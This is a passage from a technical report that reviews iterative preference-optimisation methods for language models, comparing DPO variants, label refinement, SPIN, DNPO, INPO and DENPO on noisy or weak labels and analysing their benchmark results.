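TPMM-DPO replaces the reference model with a weighted average of the parameters of all policies so far. It learns the averaging weights from preference data, with an extra term that discourages putting all the weight on one policy. Without that term, the win rate at 10% flips was 63.0% instead of 68.4%.

Part of the benefit may simply come from moving less. For small changes, averaging parameters is roughly the same as averaging log-probabilities. Suppose every exact update adds the same signal, and the reference is the equal average of all earlier policies, including the initial one. Taking the movement in round one as 1, the policy is then at

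- 1 after the first round;
- (0 + 1)/2 + 1 = 1.5 after the second;
- (0 + 1 + 1.5)/3 + 1 = 1.83 after the third.

Standard iterative DPO would be at 3, so three rounds with equal averaging move the policy slightly less far than two standard rounds. In the experiment with 10% flips, equal averaging reached 63.7% after three rounds, while standard training reached 61.5% after two and then declined. A larger β or an earlier stop might have given some of the same protection.

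The learned weights did considerably better, but their advantage was not limited to noisy labels. Merging raised the third-round win rate by 6.9 points with no labels flipped, 8.7 points with 10% flipped, and 5.7 points with 30% flipped. The results support merging as a way to train a better policy but are weaker evidence that it works by removing accumulated label errors.

### A judge weaker than the policy

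Random flips are unusually easy to correct. Robust DPO, the corrected loss described earlier, reached 65.9% in the TPMM-DPO experiment with 10% flips, well above standard DPO. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) reports that it did not help when the labels came from a weaker language model.

In their main test on mathematics, the researchers used a 2-billion-parameter model to supervise a 7-billion-parameter one. The small model wrote the demonstrations for the larger model's initial fine-tuning, and a classifier built from the same small model compared responses during DPO. The small model and the classifier both made mistakes. The researchers then used an answer key to measure accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

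| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The researchers had already discarded all but the most confident 15% of the classifier's judgements. Training on all of them gave about 32% after one round of DPO.

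Ye and colleagues also replaced the weak classifier with an oracle that checked answers against the answer key. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, DPO now improved accuracy, so the classifier's errors were a cause of the failure. This result does not show that errors from early rounds grew, because the classifier probably repeated its mistakes in every round, and each DPO round continued from the previous policy.

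Smaller values of β gave better results with oracle comparisons, but with the weak judge, DPO improved only when β was large enough, and a large β also limited how much the policy could learn. Purely random flips need the opposite remedy, a smaller β, to restore the intended update. A weak judge tends to repeat the same kind of mistake, so a larger update moves the policy further in the wrong direction.

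### Refining the demonstrations instead

*Iterative label refinement* uses comparisons to correct the training data. In each round, it splits the demonstrations in half and trains a model on each half. Each model then writes new answers for the half it was not trained on. A new answer can replace the old demonstration if the judge prefers it, but at most 15% of the demonstrations change per round. The method then trains a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the revised set.

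Ye and colleagues argue that the data improve as long as the judge is right more than half the time. That is correct if the new answers are at least as accurate as the old ones. More generally, let p be the share of correct demonstrations, q the share of correct new answers, and a the probability that the judge picks the correct one when only one is correct. If the two answers are right or wrong independently, replacement corrects (1 − p)qa of the demonstrations and spoils p(1 − q)(1 − a). The data therefore improve only while

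p/(1 − p) < [q/(1 − q)] · [a/(1 − a)].

If 40% of new answers are correct and the judge is right 70% of the time, the demonstrations can improve until about 61% are correct. With a judge who is right 60% of the time, they stop improving at 50%. Better demonstrations may raise q, but a biased judge still limits the improvement, however many rounds the developer runs.

Performance fell on all three tasks when the researchers replaced demonstrations with new answers without having the judge compare them, so the comparisons were necessary. Applying the same sampling methods to DPO brought little benefit, and the two variants had accuracies of 33.4% and 34.8% after four rounds. The advantage therefore seems to come from refining data and retraining from scratch, although the experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes.

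In a smaller study, people wrote demonstrations for 1,000 instructions and compared responses, with limits of one to two minutes per demonstration and 30 to 60 seconds per comparison. Over two rounds with a 70-billion-parameter model, label refinement again improved more than DPO. DPO with a small β rose quickly and then levelled off. The researchers reused comparisons from the β = 0.1 run for the other values of β, so those runs also received data from a different policy. The results resembled those of the simulation with poor demonstrations but reliable comparisons, which suggests that people could still compare these responses well in under a minute.

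### Labels that go out of date

A labelling rule can also become less accurate as the policy improves. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) always treats the human-written response as the winner and the current policy's response as the loser. Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to check this rule for a 7-billion-parameter model in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*. In each round, GPT-4o-mini judged about 30% of the policy's responses to be at least as good as the human ones.

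SPIN's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.7% to 59.6% in the first round, then fell to 59.0% and 58.6% in the next two. The policy's responses also changed little between rounds. These results look more like stalled training than growing errors.

The proposed method, DNPO, makes two changes. GPT-4o-mini picks the winning response in each pair, and a trainable source of random noise alters the reference model's probabilities for the losing response. This noise, which is unrelated to label errors, is meant to reduce the margin between the two responses, because the DPO loss has almost no gradient once the margin is large. With both changes, the benchmark average reached 61.2%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, it reached 52.8%, compared with 51.7% with SPIN.

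In every round, Yang and colleagues also added each change separately to the same SPIN model, and both changes helped. This isolates the benefit of each change within one round, but not the effect of wrong labels that persist. Relabelling also gives the policy information from a stronger model, so it does more than remove errors.

The direct comparisons are less convincing than the benchmarks because GPT-4o-mini, which judged the responses, had also supplied the training labels. In the last round, it preferred DNPO's responses 57.5% of the time and SPIN's 28.1%. The overlap matters because the labels can be disputed. In one published example, the prompt asks the assistant to review clothing it recently bought. In the human-written answer, the assistant says it cannot buy clothes, whereas the policy invents a blouse and praises its fit. Yang and colleagues count the invented review as the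 better answer, but a developer who values honesty might regard the original label as correct and the new one as the error.

### Larger steps and exploration

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* compares INPO with DENPO, a simplified version of the ENPO algorithm whose theorems came up earlier. Both methods trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. A fixed reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, supplied the preferences, and GPT models scored the results on several chat benchmarks. The table shows the average Arena-Hard win rate over three training runs. The starting model scored 36.4%.

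| β | Step size η | Penalty towards previous policy, β/η | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 1/3 | 0.0075 | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| 0.0025 | 2/3 | 0.00375 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| 0.00125 | 2/3 | 0.001875 | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| 0.000625 | 2/3 | 0.0009375 | 17.7% | 55.1% |

The paper describes the rows as increasing step sizes because its η is the inverse of β/η in this report's notation, so each row doubles the effect of the preference signal. In this report's notation, the last three rows have the same step size η and differ only in β. A win-rate difference of 0.1 would change the log-odds by about 13 in one exact update in the first row and by 107 in the last. A constant win-rate error of 0.01 could eventually shift a log-probability by 4 in the first row and by 16 in the last, even if the other win rates did not change. With so little regularisation, an error within one round can already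 do a lot of damage, so INPO's collapse does not require errors to build up over rounds.

A longer INPO run provides better evidence of decline over time. The researchers took the strongest INPO setting from one training run and continued it to round six. Its Arena-Hard score reached 51.8% in an earlier round but fell to 33.8% in round six, below the starting model's score. The settings stayed the same, so a larger step or smaller β cannot explain the fall. But INPO took only about 109 gradient steps per round, so the policy may still have been approaching a poorly regularised solution, without any growth in the errors. The evidence also comes from only one run, and the sixth-round policy still scored above the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, another chat benchmark.

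### What DENPO changes

DENPO keeps the ENPO loss term that favours the previous policy's responses. Averaged over those responses, this term is equivalent to a penalty on KL(π_{t−1}‖π). DENPO therefore takes smaller steps than INPO at the same nominal setting, which partly explains its stability in the last row.

DENPO also replaces ENPO's costly search for an explorer with a simpler rule, which favours responses whose probability increased in the latest update. With a penalty of strength b for moving away from π_{t−1}, the exact solution is

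explorer(y) ∝ π_{t−1}(y) · [π_t(y)/π_{t−1}(y)]^(1/b).

At b = 1, this is π_t. A smaller b exaggerates the latest change. Sampling from this policy could expose responses that the update has started to favor too much, before they become common. But it will rarely find a good response that both policies almost never give, which was the problem in the theoretical example where INPO failed.

The two methods also differ in how they select and label pairs, and DENPO used about 16 GPU-hours per round, compared with 7 for INPO. In the first round, the best DENPO setting scored lower than default INPO on both AlpacaEval measures. It was ahead on all four benchmark scores in the next two rounds, and its second-round policy beat INPO's third-round policy. Extending INPO to six rounds used a similar total amount of computation but made its results worse, so more computation alone does not explain DENPO's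 later lead.

At the weakest penalty, DENPO scores 55.1% and INPO 17.7%, which mainly shows that DENPO tolerates settings that break INPO. With each method at its best setting, DENPO leads by 4.3 points, or about 2.6 standard errors, though its setting is the best of four as scored on the same benchmark. Running INPO with only the extra penalty, and separately with only the explorer, would show whether the policy needed better data or just smaller steps.
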